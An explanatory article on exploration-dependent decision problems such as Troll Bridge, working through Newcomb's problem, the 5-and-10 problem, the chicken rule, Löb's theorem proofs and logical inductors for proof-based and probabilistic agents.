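# Exploration-dependent decision problems: do they discriminate against particular decision theories?

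## What is an exploration-dependent decision problem?

Troll Bridge is a thought experiment in decision theory, the study of rules for choosing an action given an agent's beliefs and preferences. An agent wants to cross a river by a bridge that has a troll living under it. Crossing safely is worth 10 points, staying on the near side is worth 0, and being on the bridge when the troll destroys it is worth −10. The agent knows that the troll destroys the bridge only when someone crosses "for a dumb reason". Demski (2019) introduces the problem in the post *Troll Bridge* and credits the results behind it to Sam Eisenstat.

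In most decision problems, the action and the state of the world determine the payoff. An umbrella keeps off the rain whether its owner took it because of the forecast or out of habit. The troll, however, also responds to an agent's reason for crossing, so two agents can cross the same bridge on the same day and one gets +10 while the other gets -10.

"Dumb reason" needs a precise meaning before the payoffs can be calculated, and two meanings matter most. In the logical Troll Bridge, the bridge blows up if the agent crosses and Peano arithmetic (PA) is inconsistent, meaning that it proves a contradiction. PA is a standard set of axioms for the natural numbers, which the agent uses as its logic. In the exploration-punishing Troll Bridge, the bridge blows up if the agent crosses as an exploration step, either to learn what happens or because a rule forces it to, rather than because crossing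 looks best. *Musings on Exploration* (Diffractor, 2018) describes this version with payoffs of 1, 0.5 and 0, which is the same problem on another scale. A decision problem is exploration-dependent if, as in this version, the payoff for an action depends on whether the agent took it as an exploration step or chose it because it looked best.

### Two ways to value an action

An agent that is unsure how an action will turn out can value it by its expected utility, which is the sum of the possible payoffs, each weighted by its probability. Suppose the agent assigns probability p to an explosion if it crosses. Crossing is then worth 10(1 − p) − 10p = 10 − 20p, which is better than staying whenever p is below one half. An agent that put the risk at one in a hundred would value crossing at 9.8 and should cross. The problem is that "if it crosses" can be read in two ways.

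The readings differ in Newcomb's problem, which the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A reliable predictor has already guessed the agent's choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it guessed one-boxing.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) judges an action by the outcomes one would expect on learning that one had taken it. In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) work through Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is right 99 percent of the time. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains the million, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000, or $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 plus 0.99 × $1,000, or $11,000, so the evidential agent takes one box.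 Causal decision theory (CDT) judges an action by what it would bring about. In the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a rational choice aims "for the good and not just signs of the good". Nothing the agent does now can alter what is in the opaque box, and whatever probability the agent gives to the million being there, taking the second box adds $1,000. The causal agent therefore takes both.

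Both theories need a value for every option, including the ones the agent turns down, so they need counterfactuals, which are claims about what would happen if the agent took a given action. In EDT these can be undefined. The probability of an outcome given an action is the probability of the two together divided by the probability of the action, so an agent certain that it will not take the action has to divide zero by zero. Yudkowsky and Soares, following the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn, point out that an evidential agent sure from the start that it will two-box cannot evaluate one-boxing, and so it two-boxes. An evidential agent with extreme enough starting beliefs can end up taking any action.

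A causal agent that is given a causal model doesn't need the division, because it can use the model to work out what an action would cause. But if the agent has to learn the model from experience, it faces much the same problem, because it gets no experience of actions it never takes.

### Why an agent needs to explore

The standard illustration is the simple "5-and-10 problem". An agent that cares only about money can take either a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill. It should take the ten, but *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that takes the five.

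Demski and Garrabrant's agent searches for proofs about what each choice leads to. If it proves that the five pays more than the ten, it takes the five; otherwise it takes the ten. If the agent takes the five, then "the agent takes the ten" is false. In ordinary logic a false sentence implies everything, so the sentence "if the agent takes the ten, it gets nothing" is true. A proof of that sentence, together with the obvious fact that the five pays 5, would make the agent take the five. A proof of the sentence would therefore make it true. Löb's theorem says that if a system can prove that a sentence is true if provable, then it can prove the sentence. So the sentence is provable even though the reasoning seems circular, and given enough time to search, the agent finds the proof and takes the five. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof.

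Agents that learn by betting can get stuck in the same way. A logical inductor is an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements, and improves them over time, by running a market in which programs bet against one another. The agent uses the market's prices as its beliefs and takes whichever bill has the higher expected value at those prices. Garrabrant (2017), in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, imagines that one trader in this market starts with most of the money. The trader bets that if the agent takes the five it will get 5, and that if the agent takes the ten it will get, say, 0. Each bet is conditional, so the market voids it and refunds the stake if the agent doesn't take that bill.

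At those prices the agent takes the five. The trader's bet on the five comes out as predicted, and the market voids and refunds its bet on the ten, so the trader starts the next round as rich as before and does the same again. Traders who know what a ten-dollar bill is worth lack the money to move the price, and they can't earn it here because the market refunds their bets on the ten too.

The example is a simplified stand-in for harder problems, where the agent cannot prove what its actions lead to and has to generalise from cases it has seen. One commenter on Garrabrant's post notes that, in the simplified example, a logical inductor will take the ten if it gives probability 1 to whatever has a proof and keeps its beliefs consistent with one another.

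An agent that never quite rules out taking the ten may still go wrong. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of an agent that always turns left and knows it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits. The agent can work out what to expect on turning right without dividing by zero, but it expects what would happen to a machine with damaged circuits. It therefore keeps turning left, even if the right-hand path is better. A small probability of taking the ten does not bankrupt the rich trader either, because the market settles a bet on the ten only in rounds where the agent takes it. When a reader suggested adding traders who would hold the probability of every action above some minimum, the answer was that the agent must actually take the action now and then.

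### The chicken rule and random exploration

For agents that reason by proof, the usual remedy is the chicken rule. Before doing anything else, the agent looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and if it finds one, it takes that action at once. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle*, an early post that formalises updateless decision theory (UDT), credits the idea to Vladimir Nesov and the post's author and calls it playing chicken with the universe.

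If the agent's logic proves only truths, the rule works without ever being triggered. If the logic proved "the agent will not take the ten", the agent would take the ten, and the logic would have proved a falsehood. So the agent cannot prove in advance what it will do, which means it cannot derive the empty implications behind the spurious proof.

Demski also describes some looser versions of this rule. An agent that works with probabilities can take any action to which it assigns probability zero, or any action whose probability falls below some small number ε. It can also take random actions with probability ε. This last policy, called random exploration, is the usual practice in machine learning.

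Random exploration bankrupts the rich trader if the agent takes the ten at random in about one in a hundred rounds, whatever its market price. In those rounds the trader's bet that the ten is worth 0 settles at 10, and the trader loses money. As its losses add up, the price of the ten recovers, and the agent comes to take the ten in all but a small share of rounds. Demski and Garrabrant add that the agent must not be able to tell when it is about to explore. If it could, it might treat exploration rounds as a separate case and learn nothing from them about the other rounds.

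Exploration has drawbacks. Some actions are not worth trying even once, and Diffractor's examples include launching a nuclear arsenal and flying downward when already near the ground. Estimates are also poor for actions the agent rarely tries. The agent calculates an action's conditional value by dividing by the probability of taking it, so if that probability is one in a hundred, an error of 0.01 points before the division becomes an error of one point.

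The larger problem, according to Garrabrant, is that an agent that explores can take any given action in two ways. It may take the ten because the ten looks best, or because the exploration clause was triggered. One way may need more computing time than the other, and one may be easier for outsiders to predict. If anything in the environment reacts to such a difference, the reward for the action depends on how the agent came to take it, so what the agent learns by exploring may not hold when it acts by choice.

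In Demski and Garrabrant's example, an exploring agent applies to be a security guard, and the interviewer is a superb judge of character or can read the agent's source code. The agent might get away with stealing as a rare experiment, since the interviewer may fail to foresee it or may dismiss it as a one-time anomaly, but it would not get the job if it stole habitually. Exploring therefore makes the agent overestimate the value of stealing. In the exploration-punishing Troll Bridge problem, exploring instead makes the agent underestimate the value of crossing. An agent that has only crossed by exploring has averaged -10 from the bridge, however many trials it has run, and has never seen the +10 that a deliberate crossing would bring.

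The logical Troll Bridge belongs to the same family because of the chicken rule. An inconsistent system proves every sentence, including "the agent will not cross", and that sentence sets the rule off. As Diffractor observes, a proof-based agent can "explore" into a bad action only if PA is inconsistent, which is exactly when the troll blows up the bridge. (Demski shows that an agent acting only on proofs then proves that crossing would end in an explosion, and stays where it is.)

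Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, usually assumes a fixed environment that reacts only to the agent's actions, but problems that break this assumption are an active research topic. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, study environments that respond to the agent's policy, its whole rule for choosing, with Newcomb's problem as an example. A troll that watches for exploration has to know more than the policy, because two agents may cross with the same probability but differ in which clause of their program makes them cross.

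### What "discriminates" can mean

A natural complaint is that such a troll discriminates against certain decision theories. This can mean at least three things, and one can be true when another is false.

In an exploration-dependent decision problem, the outcome can depend on the procedure the agent uses to choose. Yudkowsky and Soares mention a mind reader who pays a million dollars to anyone who follows EDT, and they grant that no theory is safe from such treatment. They say Newcomb's predictor is different because it responds only to whether the agent will one-box, not to how the agent reaches that choice. The exploration-punishing troll does inspect the agent's procedure, since it has to know which part of the program produced the crossing.

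It can also mean that followers of one theory earn less than followers of another. Skalse (2021), in *A General Counterexample to Any Decision Theory and Some Responses*, shows that this can happen without any inspection of the agent, using a construction that works against any theory. The agent may take one of two boxes. The transparent box holds $1,000. The opaque box is empty if the theory permits taking it, and otherwise holds $2,000. If the theory tells its followers to take the transparent box, they get $1,000 and anyone who does the opposite gets $2,000. If it tells them to take the opaque box, they get nothing and the others get $1,000. Whoever fills the boxes has to know the theory but not who will choose, and every agent finds the same two boxes.

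The most serious meaning is that the lower earnings show a fault in the theory. Earnings alone cannot establish this, as Wells shows with a case in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*. In "Bluecomb", the boxes are the same as in Newcomb's problem, but the million goes to people whom an observer judges to have blue eyes. Blue, who has blue eyes, takes one box every month and grows rich. Green, who does not, takes both and makes $1,000 each time. Blue is richer but chooses badly, because taking both boxes would earn Blue another $1,000 each month. CDT and EDT agree that Blue should take both, given that the agents know their own eye colour.

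Sometimes, though, people do earn less because they chose badly. In another of Wells's cases, a fair coin decides whether a box holds a cheque for $6,000 or a bill for $4,000, and each player may take the box free or pay $3,000 for it. On average, those who take it free gain $1,000 and those who pay lose $2,000. Everyone had the same opportunities, so the difference in average earnings can only come from their choices.

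Is Newcomb's problem more like the eyes or the coin? One-boxers end up richer. In *Why Ain'cha Rich?*, Lewis (1981) replied that two-boxers never had a choice about the million, because it was already missing when they chose. He did not think this would convert anyone. An evidential theorist can consistently deny that the rich one-boxers were irrational, and Lewis called the result a standoff.

Writers on Troll Bridge have split in a similar way. Diffractor calls the exploration-punishing version "an unfair environment". It takes away randomised trials, which a learner uses to find out what causes what, and some variant of it will punish almost any learner with an exploration step. Demski, replying to a comment on the logical version and its probabilistic cousins, says that the troll's definition of a dumb reason is supposed to be tailored to the theory under criticism, so that the theory's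 own supporters would agree that the reason is bad. If they do agree, the tailoring is not a defect, because they have admitted the fault. Some supporters of proof-based decision theory disagree, and told Demski that the agent that refuses to cross is reasoning perfectly well and that the problem is unfair.

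## Why does an agent that acts only on proofs refuse to cross the bridge?

A proof-based agent searches for proofs about the utility of each action and takes the action with the highest utility it can prove. At the logical Troll Bridge, this agent doesn't cross. It also proves that the bridge will blow up if it crosses, which is more than it needs to prove in order to refuse. The argument depends on what Peano arithmetic can prove about its own proofs.

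### Löb's theorem

The axioms of PA are about numbers, but a proof is a finite string of symbols, and a number can encode any such string, so a claim about proofs can be restated as a claim about numbers. Logicians write □X for the sentence of arithmetic that means "PA has a proof of X", and ⊥ for a contradiction, so □⊥ means that PA is inconsistent.

If PA proves X, then it also proves □X, because the proof of X can be checked in PA. PA proves that this holds, so it proves "if □X, then □□X". It also proves that if X and "if X then Y" are both provable in PA, then so is Y.

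PA cannot in general derive X from □X. Anyone who trusts PA will accept "if PA proves X, then X is true" for every sentence X. But by Löb's theorem, which also lay behind the spurious proof in the 5-and-10 problem, PA proves "if □X, then X" only when it also proves X. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) states the theorem for any formal system that includes PA. In Bailitis's (2024) formulation, one may assume that a sentence is provable when proving it in PA. Löb published the result in 1955, in answer to a problem that Leon Henkin had posed three years earlier.

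Löb's theorem is easier to believe if one starts from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which no consistent system that includes PA can prove its own consistency. Suppose PA proves "if □X, then X", and add "not X" to PA as a new axiom. The enlarged system proves that PA has no proof of X, since such a proof would make X true, contradicting the new axiom. But if PA has no proof of X, adding "not X" to it cannot produce a contradiction. So the enlarged system proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's theorem it must be inconsistent. This means that "not X" contradicts PA, so PA proves X. nLab's *Löb's theorem* describes the result as a generalisation of Gödel's theorem, which is the special case in which X is a contradiction.

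Barasz and colleagues use Löb's theorem to get two programs to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma. In this game, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if they both cooperate than if they both defect. Their program FairBot reads its opponent's code and cooperates if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate with it. When FairBot meets a copy of itself, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both seem self-consistent. Let X be "FairBot cooperates with FairBot". FairBot's code makes X true if PA proves X, and PA can prove this fact from the code. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves X, and the two copies cooperate. The same kind of reasoning has a worse result at the bridge, where it leads the agent to refuse to cross.

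### The bridge and the agent as programs

The troll's rule takes three lines:

```
if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent:   payoff = -10
else if the agent crosses:                     payoff = +10
else:                                          payoff =   0
```

The agent in *Troll Bridge* tries the possible payoffs from the top down, and looks for a proof that one of its actions guarantees the payoff in question:

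```
1. if PA proves "if I cross, the payoff is +10":       cross
2. else if PA proves "if I stay, the payoff is +10":   stay
3. else if PA proves "if I cross, the payoff is 0":    cross
4. else if PA proves "if I stay, the payoff is 0":     stay
5. else:                                               stay
```

The agent's code includes lines 2 and 3 because the agent is a general one that checks every combination of action and payoff, even though staying never yields +10 and crossing never yields 0. The code also refers to the agent itself, which is harmless because there are standard ways to write a program that refers to its own source code.

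A real program could not carry out these searches, because it cannot check proofs of every length. The agent is an idealisation that is always right about whether a proof exists. Barasz and colleagues note that Löb's theorem has versions for proofs of limited length, so results of this kind carry over to programs that limit their search, provided the limit is large enough.

The code has no separate chicken rule, but line 1 has the same effect. If PA proved "the agent will not cross", it would also prove every sentence that begins "if the agent crosses", including "if the agent crosses, it gets +10", and the agent would then cross.

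### The proof, line by line

Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". We will show that PA proves "if □B, then B". By Löb's theorem, it follows that PA proves B. PA can carry out each of the following steps.

1. Assume □B, that is, assume PA proves that crossing pays −10.
2. Assume also that the agent crosses.
3. Only lines 1 and 3 of the code lead to crossing. So PA proves either that crossing pays +10 or that crossing pays 0.
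4. PA therefore has two proofs that give crossing different payoffs. Together they amount to a proof that the agent does not cross.
5. If PA proves that the agent does not cross, it also proves "if the agent crosses, the payoff is +10", because the "if" part is false. PA can verify that it has this proof, and can see from line 1 that the agent will then cross. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
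6. PA now proves both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't, so PA is inconsistent.
7. The agent crosses and PA is inconsistent, so the troll blows up the bridge and the payoff is −10.
8. Drop the assumption from step 2. What remains is "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10", which is B.
9. Drop the assumption from step 1. What remains is "if □B, then B", and it no longer depends on any assumption.
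10. By Löb's theorem, PA proves B.

Most accounts leave out steps 4 and 5. Demski goes straight from step 3 to the inconsistency of PA, arguing that the payoff can't be both −10 and +10. But "if the agent crosses, it gets +10" and "if the agent crosses, it gets −10" don't contradict each other, since both are true if the agent doesn't cross. They lead to a contradiction only if PA also proves that the agent crosses, which it does in step 5. A reader of *Troll Bridge* got stuck here and then worked out the missing step in the comments.

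Assume that PA proves only true sentences. Then B is true, since PA proves it. If line 1 or line 3 applied, the agent would cross and get +10 or 0, but by B, crossing pays −10. If line 2 applied, the agent would stay and get +10, but the troll's rule gives 0 for staying. So none of the first three lines applies. PA proves that staying pays 0 directly from the troll's rule, so line 4 applies and the agent stays.

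### Using Löb's theorem under an assumption

The order of the last three steps matters. Demski's version makes the outer assumption that the agent crosses, then applies Löb's theorem under that assumption. Stuart Armstrong, a researcher who discussed the proof with Demski in the comments, objected that this is not a valid use of the theorem. Using it this way amounts to adopting a rule that if PA proves "if A, then (if □X, then X)", it also proves "if A, then X".

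Armstrong's counterexample takes A to be the sentence "if □X, then X". The premise of the rule is then trivial, because it is "A implies A". The conclusion is "if (if □X, then X), then X", which PA does not prove for some X. When X is a contradiction, for example, the conclusion is equivalent to the claim that PA is inconsistent, which PA does not prove if its theorems are true.

The proof above avoids the problem by dropping the inner assumption, that the agent crosses, before the outer one. It does this at step 8, where the inner assumption becomes the "if" part of B. No assumptions remain when the proof uses Löb's theorem, and the theorem applies to the whole conditional B rather than to "the payoff is −10". Demski's proofs for other kinds of agent, later in the same post, drop the assumptions in the same order.

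Armstrong also mentioned a valid version of the rule, in which "provable" means provable from PA with A added as an axiom. That version works here too, because proving "the payoff is −10" from PA plus "the agent crosses" is the same as proving B from PA alone. The conclusion therefore holds despite the objection to how the argument was written.

### Why the certainty is odd

The bridge is safe only if PA is consistent, and PA cannot prove its own consistency. An agent that requires a proof of safety will therefore not get one, so it is unsurprising that the agent stays. Demski accepts this. If PA had proved nothing about crossing, the agent would have gone down the same list and stayed at line 4, and we would say that it did not know what crossing leads to.

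Instead it has a proof that crossing leads to an explosion. Yet if PA is consistent, as most people who use it believe, a one-line program that just crosses would collect +10 from the same troll. The agent's proof also has a stranger consequence. The troll blows up the bridge only if PA is inconsistent, so PA proves "if the agent crosses, PA is inconsistent". The agent is choosing as if a step onto the bridge could break arithmetic. (Whether this is a fault in the agent is a separate dispute.)

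PA never proves that this agent will not cross, because line 1 would then make it cross. The refusal therefore differs from the earlier case, in which a spurious proof made an agent take five dollars instead of ten, since that proof relied on the agent not taking the ten. Within PA, it remains possible that the agent crosses, but only if PA is inconsistent. In that case PA proves everything, including the sentence that line 1 looks for.

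B is a sound inference for an outside observer. As one commenter on *Troll Bridge* points out, an observer who knows the agent's code and sees it start to cross should conclude that the agent's logic is inconsistent and expect an explosion. It is odd that the agent uses this inference to decide whether to cross.

### Where the problem came from

The problem began as a counterexample to a proposal about counterfactuals. At a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in Berkeley, Scott Garrabrant and others discussed a conjecture they nicknamed the "trolljecture". The conjecture was that proof length separates genuine consequences of an action from spurious ones when the agent will not take the action. If "the agent does this, so that happens" has a much shorter proof than "the agent does this, so that does not happen", the first describes a genuine consequence.

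This idea, known as proof-length counterfactuals, gives the right answer in easy cases. The problem description is enough to prove that taking a ten-dollar bill yields ten dollars. A proof that taking it yields nothing is longer, because it must first show that the agent won't take the bill, which requires working through the agent's whole decision.

Sam Eisenstat refuted the conjecture in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. His example has two actions. The first yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it is not, and the second yields 5. Subtracting 5 from each payoff and doubling the result gives the payoffs of Troll Bridge. Eisenstat's agent is simpler than Demski's. It takes the first action if PA proves that doing so yields 10, and otherwise takes the second.

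Eisenstat's proof begins with the supposition that the agent crosses and does not get −10. Then PA is consistent, because otherwise the bridge would have blown up. The agent's search must also have succeeded, so PA proves that crossing yields +10. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent crosses. Since PA is consistent and proves both statements, it cannot also prove that crossing yields −10, so it cannot refute the supposition. This means that PA with the supposition added as an axiom is consistent. Because this conclusion follows from the supposition, the enlarged system proves its own consistency, and by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem it is inconsistent. PA therefore refutes the supposition, which means that it proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

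PA cannot prove that crossing doesn't yield −10. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so the agent's search would succeed, and the agent would cross and get −10. A proof that crossing never yields −10 would therefore show that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove. Since PA has a short proof that crossing yields −10 and no proof that it doesn't, the conjecture counts −10 as the genuine consequence of crossing. By the same test, the inconsistency of PA is also a genuine consequence of crossing.

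Eisenstat has a second version that answers a possible objection, that the conjecture was not meant for comparing a short proof with no proof at all. In this version, the agent looks only at proofs up to some length n. PA can now prove that crossing pays +10, because it can prove that the agent doesn't cross by tracing the agent's whole run, and any claim about what happens if the agent crosses then follows. But that proof must be longer than n, or the agent would have found it and crossed. The length of the proof that crossing pays −10 grows only with the logarithm of n, so for a large enough n, the wrong consequence has by far the shorter proof.

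Eisenstat locates the trouble in the step from "the agent crosses" back to "its search must have succeeded". The search causes the agent to cross, so this step reasons from an effect to its cause. The step is logically valid, but it isn't what people mean when they ask what would happen if the agent crossed. In a causal model, one answers that question by cutting the links between the action and its causes, then following only the effects. Eisenstat says there is not yet a good equivalent of this operation for logical facts.

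*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tries to save the conjecture by adding the consistency of PA to the premises before comparing proofs. Together with "the agent crosses", this makes the premises contradictory, so every statement has a proof and only the proof lengths can differ. In Eisenstat's example, the comparison now seems to give the right answer, because +10 follows directly from the troll's rule, while −10 requires a longer proof using Gödel's theorem. Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too, but remarks in *A new proposal for logical counterfactuals* that it was not deep, since it is easy to generate statements that are hard to evaluate.

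### Does the result depend on the agent's default action?

Armstrong was also suspicious of how much the argument depended on the way the agent was written. If the last line of the agent's code said "cross" instead of "stay", the agent might cross without having proved anything good about crossing. Step 3 of the proof would then fail, because it assumes that an agent that crosses has found a proof that crossing yields +10 or 0.

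For the five-line agent above, the change makes no difference. PA proves that staying yields 0, so the agent never gets past line 4, and PA can verify this too. The objection does work against Eisenstat's simpler agent, which makes one search and then falls back on a default. If its default is to cross, it crosses regardless of what the search finds and gets +10.

Demski gave two replies. First, if an agent reasons sensibly only with the right default action, somebody has to explain how to choose that default in advance, which seems impossible. Second, the troll can be changed so that it blows up the bridge if PA is inconsistent or if the agent crosses by default, since crossing by default is arguably crossing for a dumb reason.

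Demski had not checked the proof for this troll in detail, but it is easy to check for Eisenstat's agent with the new default. Assume that PA proves crossing pays −10. If the agent crosses by default, the troll blows up the bridge. If it crosses because it has proved that crossing pays +10, then PA proves both payoffs and therefore proves that the agent doesn't cross. PA also proves from the code that this agent always crosses, so PA is inconsistent and the troll again blows up the bridge. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing pays −10. This agent then crosses anyway, by default, and is blown up. As Demski notes, an agent facing the adjusted troll no longer reasons as if it controlled the consistency of PA, but it is still certain of an explosion.

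Armstrong also described a general agent that goes through the payoffs from highest to lowest and tries every action for each. Armstrong first thought that the proof would fail for this agent, but conceded after Demski went through the cases. The order in which the agent tries the actions can matter, although both took it to be unimportant. Swapping lines 1 and 2 of the five-line agent makes it look first for a proof that staying pays +10. If PA were inconsistent, this agent would find such a proof and stay. PA can therefore prove that if the agent crosses, PA is consistent, and so crossing pays +10. The agent looks for this proof next, finds it, and crosses safely. The original troll can stop only agents that would cross if PA were inconsistent.

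The troll can be adjusted for this agent too, so that it blows up the bridge if the agent crosses even though PA has proved that the agent will not. Assume again that PA proves crossing pays −10, and that the agent crosses. The agent must have found a proof that crossing pays +10 or 0. Together the two proofs show that the agent does not cross, so the troll blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem then applies as before, and the agent with the swapped lines does not cross.

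## Does uncertainty or random exploration get the agent across?

An agent that acts only on proofs can reasonably refuse to cross, since it cannot prove that crossing is safe and cannot take a calculated risk. An agent that uses probabilities can take such a risk, so if it is nearly sure that its logic is consistent, it should be able to cross and accept a small chance of an explosion. In *Troll Bridge*, Demski argues that it still refuses, and considers this the more serious result. Both agents reason strangely, but only the probabilistic agent seems to make the wrong decision.

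### A probabilistic agent at the bridge

Write P(cross) and P(stay) for the probabilities that the agent gives to its own two actions. Its code is short:

```
1. if P(cross) = 0:       cross
2. else if P(stay) = 0:   stay
3. else:                  take the action with the higher expected payoff
                          (stay if they are equal)
```

Lines 1 and 2 are a chicken rule. They also keep the agent from dividing by zero, because it reaches line 3 only if both actions have nonzero probability. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of line 1.

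Demski assumes that the agent's probabilities respect logic, so anything PA refutes has probability 0. Suppose also that everything PA does not refute has positive probability. Then line 1 applies exactly when PA refutes "the agent crosses", which, as with the proof-based agent, happens only if PA is inconsistent. So this troll, like the logical troll, blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent.

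Let B again be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the payoff is −10". PA can carry out the following argument.

1. Assume that PA proves B.
2. Assume also that the agent crosses. It does so because of line 1 or line 3.
3. Since PA proves B, it refutes "the agent crosses and the payoff is not −10", so that sentence has probability 0. If crossing has any probability at all, its expected payoff is therefore −10. The expected payoff of staying is 0.
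4. Line 3 would have made the agent stay, so the agent must be crossing because of line 1.
5. The troll blows up the bridge, and the payoff is −10.
6. Drop the assumption that the agent crosses. What remains is B.
7. Drop the assumption that PA proves B. What remains is "if PA proves B, then B", and by Löb's theorem PA proves B.

The agent therefore gives B probability 1, values crossing at −10 and doesn't cross. Demski also considers an agent that crosses when the two payoffs are equal, and changes the troll to punish ties as well. This change isn't strictly needed, because step 3 fixes the payoffs at −10 and 0, so there is no tie.

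### Why the size of the loss makes no difference

The only fact about the payoffs used in step 3 is that an explosion is worse than staying. Demski points out that the agent would still refuse to cross if an explosion reduced its payoff by 0.000001 instead of 10.

By comparison, in the ordinary calculation, an agent that is 99 percent confident in its own logic values crossing at 9.8 if an explosion means a loss of 10, as in the earlier example. If the loss is 0.000001, crossing is worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 0.000001, which is 9.9 to seven decimal places. Crossing is then worth the risk for any agent whose confidence in its logic is above about one in ten million.

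The probabilistic agent can share that 99 percent confidence and still refuse. Line 3 uses the probability of an explosion given that the agent crosses, which can be very different from the overall probability that PA is inconsistent. Suppose the agent gives "PA is inconsistent" a probability of 0.01. By line 1, it would cross if PA were inconsistent. Once it has proved B, it also knows that it would cross only if PA were inconsistent. So "the agent crosses" and "PA is inconsistent" are equivalent, and both have probability 0.01. The probability of inconsistency given that the agent crosses is therefore 0.01 divided by 0.01, or 1. The agent stays in all the possibilities that make up the other 99 percent, so they don't affect the value of crossing.

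One commenter on Demski's post objected that a safe crossing was 99 percent likely, so an agent that handled uncertainty reasonably would cross. Demski replied that whatever probability the agent first assigns to B, it has to raise that probability to 1 when it finds the proof of B.

In the same discussion, Demski conceded that the proof-based agent might be reasoning sensibly. Such an agent never takes risks, so if it crossed a bridge that it could not prove safe, it would have good reason to think its logic had gone wrong. The probabilistic agent does take risks, so it could cross as a gamble with good odds. Its only reason to think that crossing is a sign of bad logic is the circular argument itself.

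### From the chicken rule to random exploration

It is tempting to answer that the agent should just try the bridge. If it crossed now and then regardless of its beliefs, it would presumably find out that crossing was safe. Demski responds that random exploration is a close relative of the chicken rule, and arranges that rule and its looser versions in a chain to show it:

- Take any action that you have proved you will not take.
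- Take any action to which you give probability 0.
- Take any action to which you give a probability below some small number ε.
- With probability ε, take an action at random.

The two rules at the top are the same rule if the agent's probabilities respect logic and it gives nonzero probability to everything it cannot refute. Raising the threshold from 0 to ε extends the rule to actions the agent would almost never take, for which its estimates are likely to be poor. Random exploration has much the same effect, except that an outside source of randomness, rather than the agent's own probabilities, determines when it does something unexpected.

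The rules also serve similar purposes, since the chicken rule lets the agent reason sensibly about every action and random exploration gives it some experience of every action.

In practice, the chicken rule never makes the agent do anything if PA is consistent, but an exploring agent does sometimes explore. A troll that punishes exploration will therefore blow up some bridges with the agent on them.

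Demski's exploring agent faces the bridge repeatedly. In each round, with a small probability, it explores by flipping a coin to decide whether to cross. Otherwise it follows the probabilistic agent's code, except that it breaks ties at random. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses while exploring or if Peano arithmetic is inconsistent.

The proof barely changes. Suppose that PA proves B for some round and that the agent crosses in that round. The agent knows that crossing yields −10 and staying yields 0, so it can't have chosen to cross because crossing looked better. It crossed either because it was exploring or because the chicken rule applied, and the troll punishes both, so the payoff is −10. This proves B under the assumption that PA proves B, and Löb's theorem again removes the assumption.

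Exploration doesn't correct the agent's mistake, because the results depend on what the agent already believes. Suppose the agent explores in 2 rounds out of 100, crossing in one and staying in the other. If it chooses to cross in the remaining 98 rounds, it gets +10 each time and −10 for the explored crossing, for a total of 970 points over 99 crossings, or about 9.8 each. If it chooses to stay in those 98 rounds, its only crossing is the explored one, so its average for crossing is −10.

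### Agents that learn mathematics by betting

These proofs assume that the agent already knows every consequence of its axioms. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) notes that the dominant theories of rational choice share this assumption, and that it is unrealistic when, for example, someone offers the agent a bet on a remote digit of π. Demski thinks the argument still works without this assumption, provided that the agent respects the proofs it can find and eventually finds this one. But ordinary probability theory doesn't explain well how an agent should change its beliefs when it discovers a proof.

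Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) developed logical inductors, the betting markets from the 5-and-10 example, to supply such an account. Their paper *Logical Induction* starts from a problem with the laws of probability, which require a reasoner to be at least as sure of a claim as of anything that implies it. Suppose the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. This follows from 1 + 1 = 2, as every mathematical truth does, so a reasoner must be at least as sure of it as of 1 + 1 = 2. No one who hasn't calculated the digit can meet that requirement.

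In a logical inductor, each mathematical sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A price of 30 cents on a given day means the inductor gives the sentence a 30 percent probability that day. A slow, mechanical process runs alongside the market and publishes theorems. By day n, for instance, it might have published every theorem of PA with a proof of at most n characters. Traders are programs that read the price history and place orders.

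Prices form a logical inductor if no polynomial-time trader can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount. A trader runs in polynomial time if its computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the day number. If the prices ignored a pattern that such a trader could detect, the trader could exploit it forever, so the prices must come to reflect every such pattern, and they often do so long before the official proofs arrive. For example, if the digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents for large n.

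An agent that acts on these prices creates a loop, because its actions and the prices depend on each other. Garrabrant and colleagues deal with a similar loop in the sentence "this sentence is true if and only if its price is below 50 cents". Traders would buy at any price below 50 cents, because the sentence would be true, and sell at any other price, because it would be false. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore allow only trading strategies that respond smoothly to price, which ensures there is always a price at which the traders neither buy nor sell.

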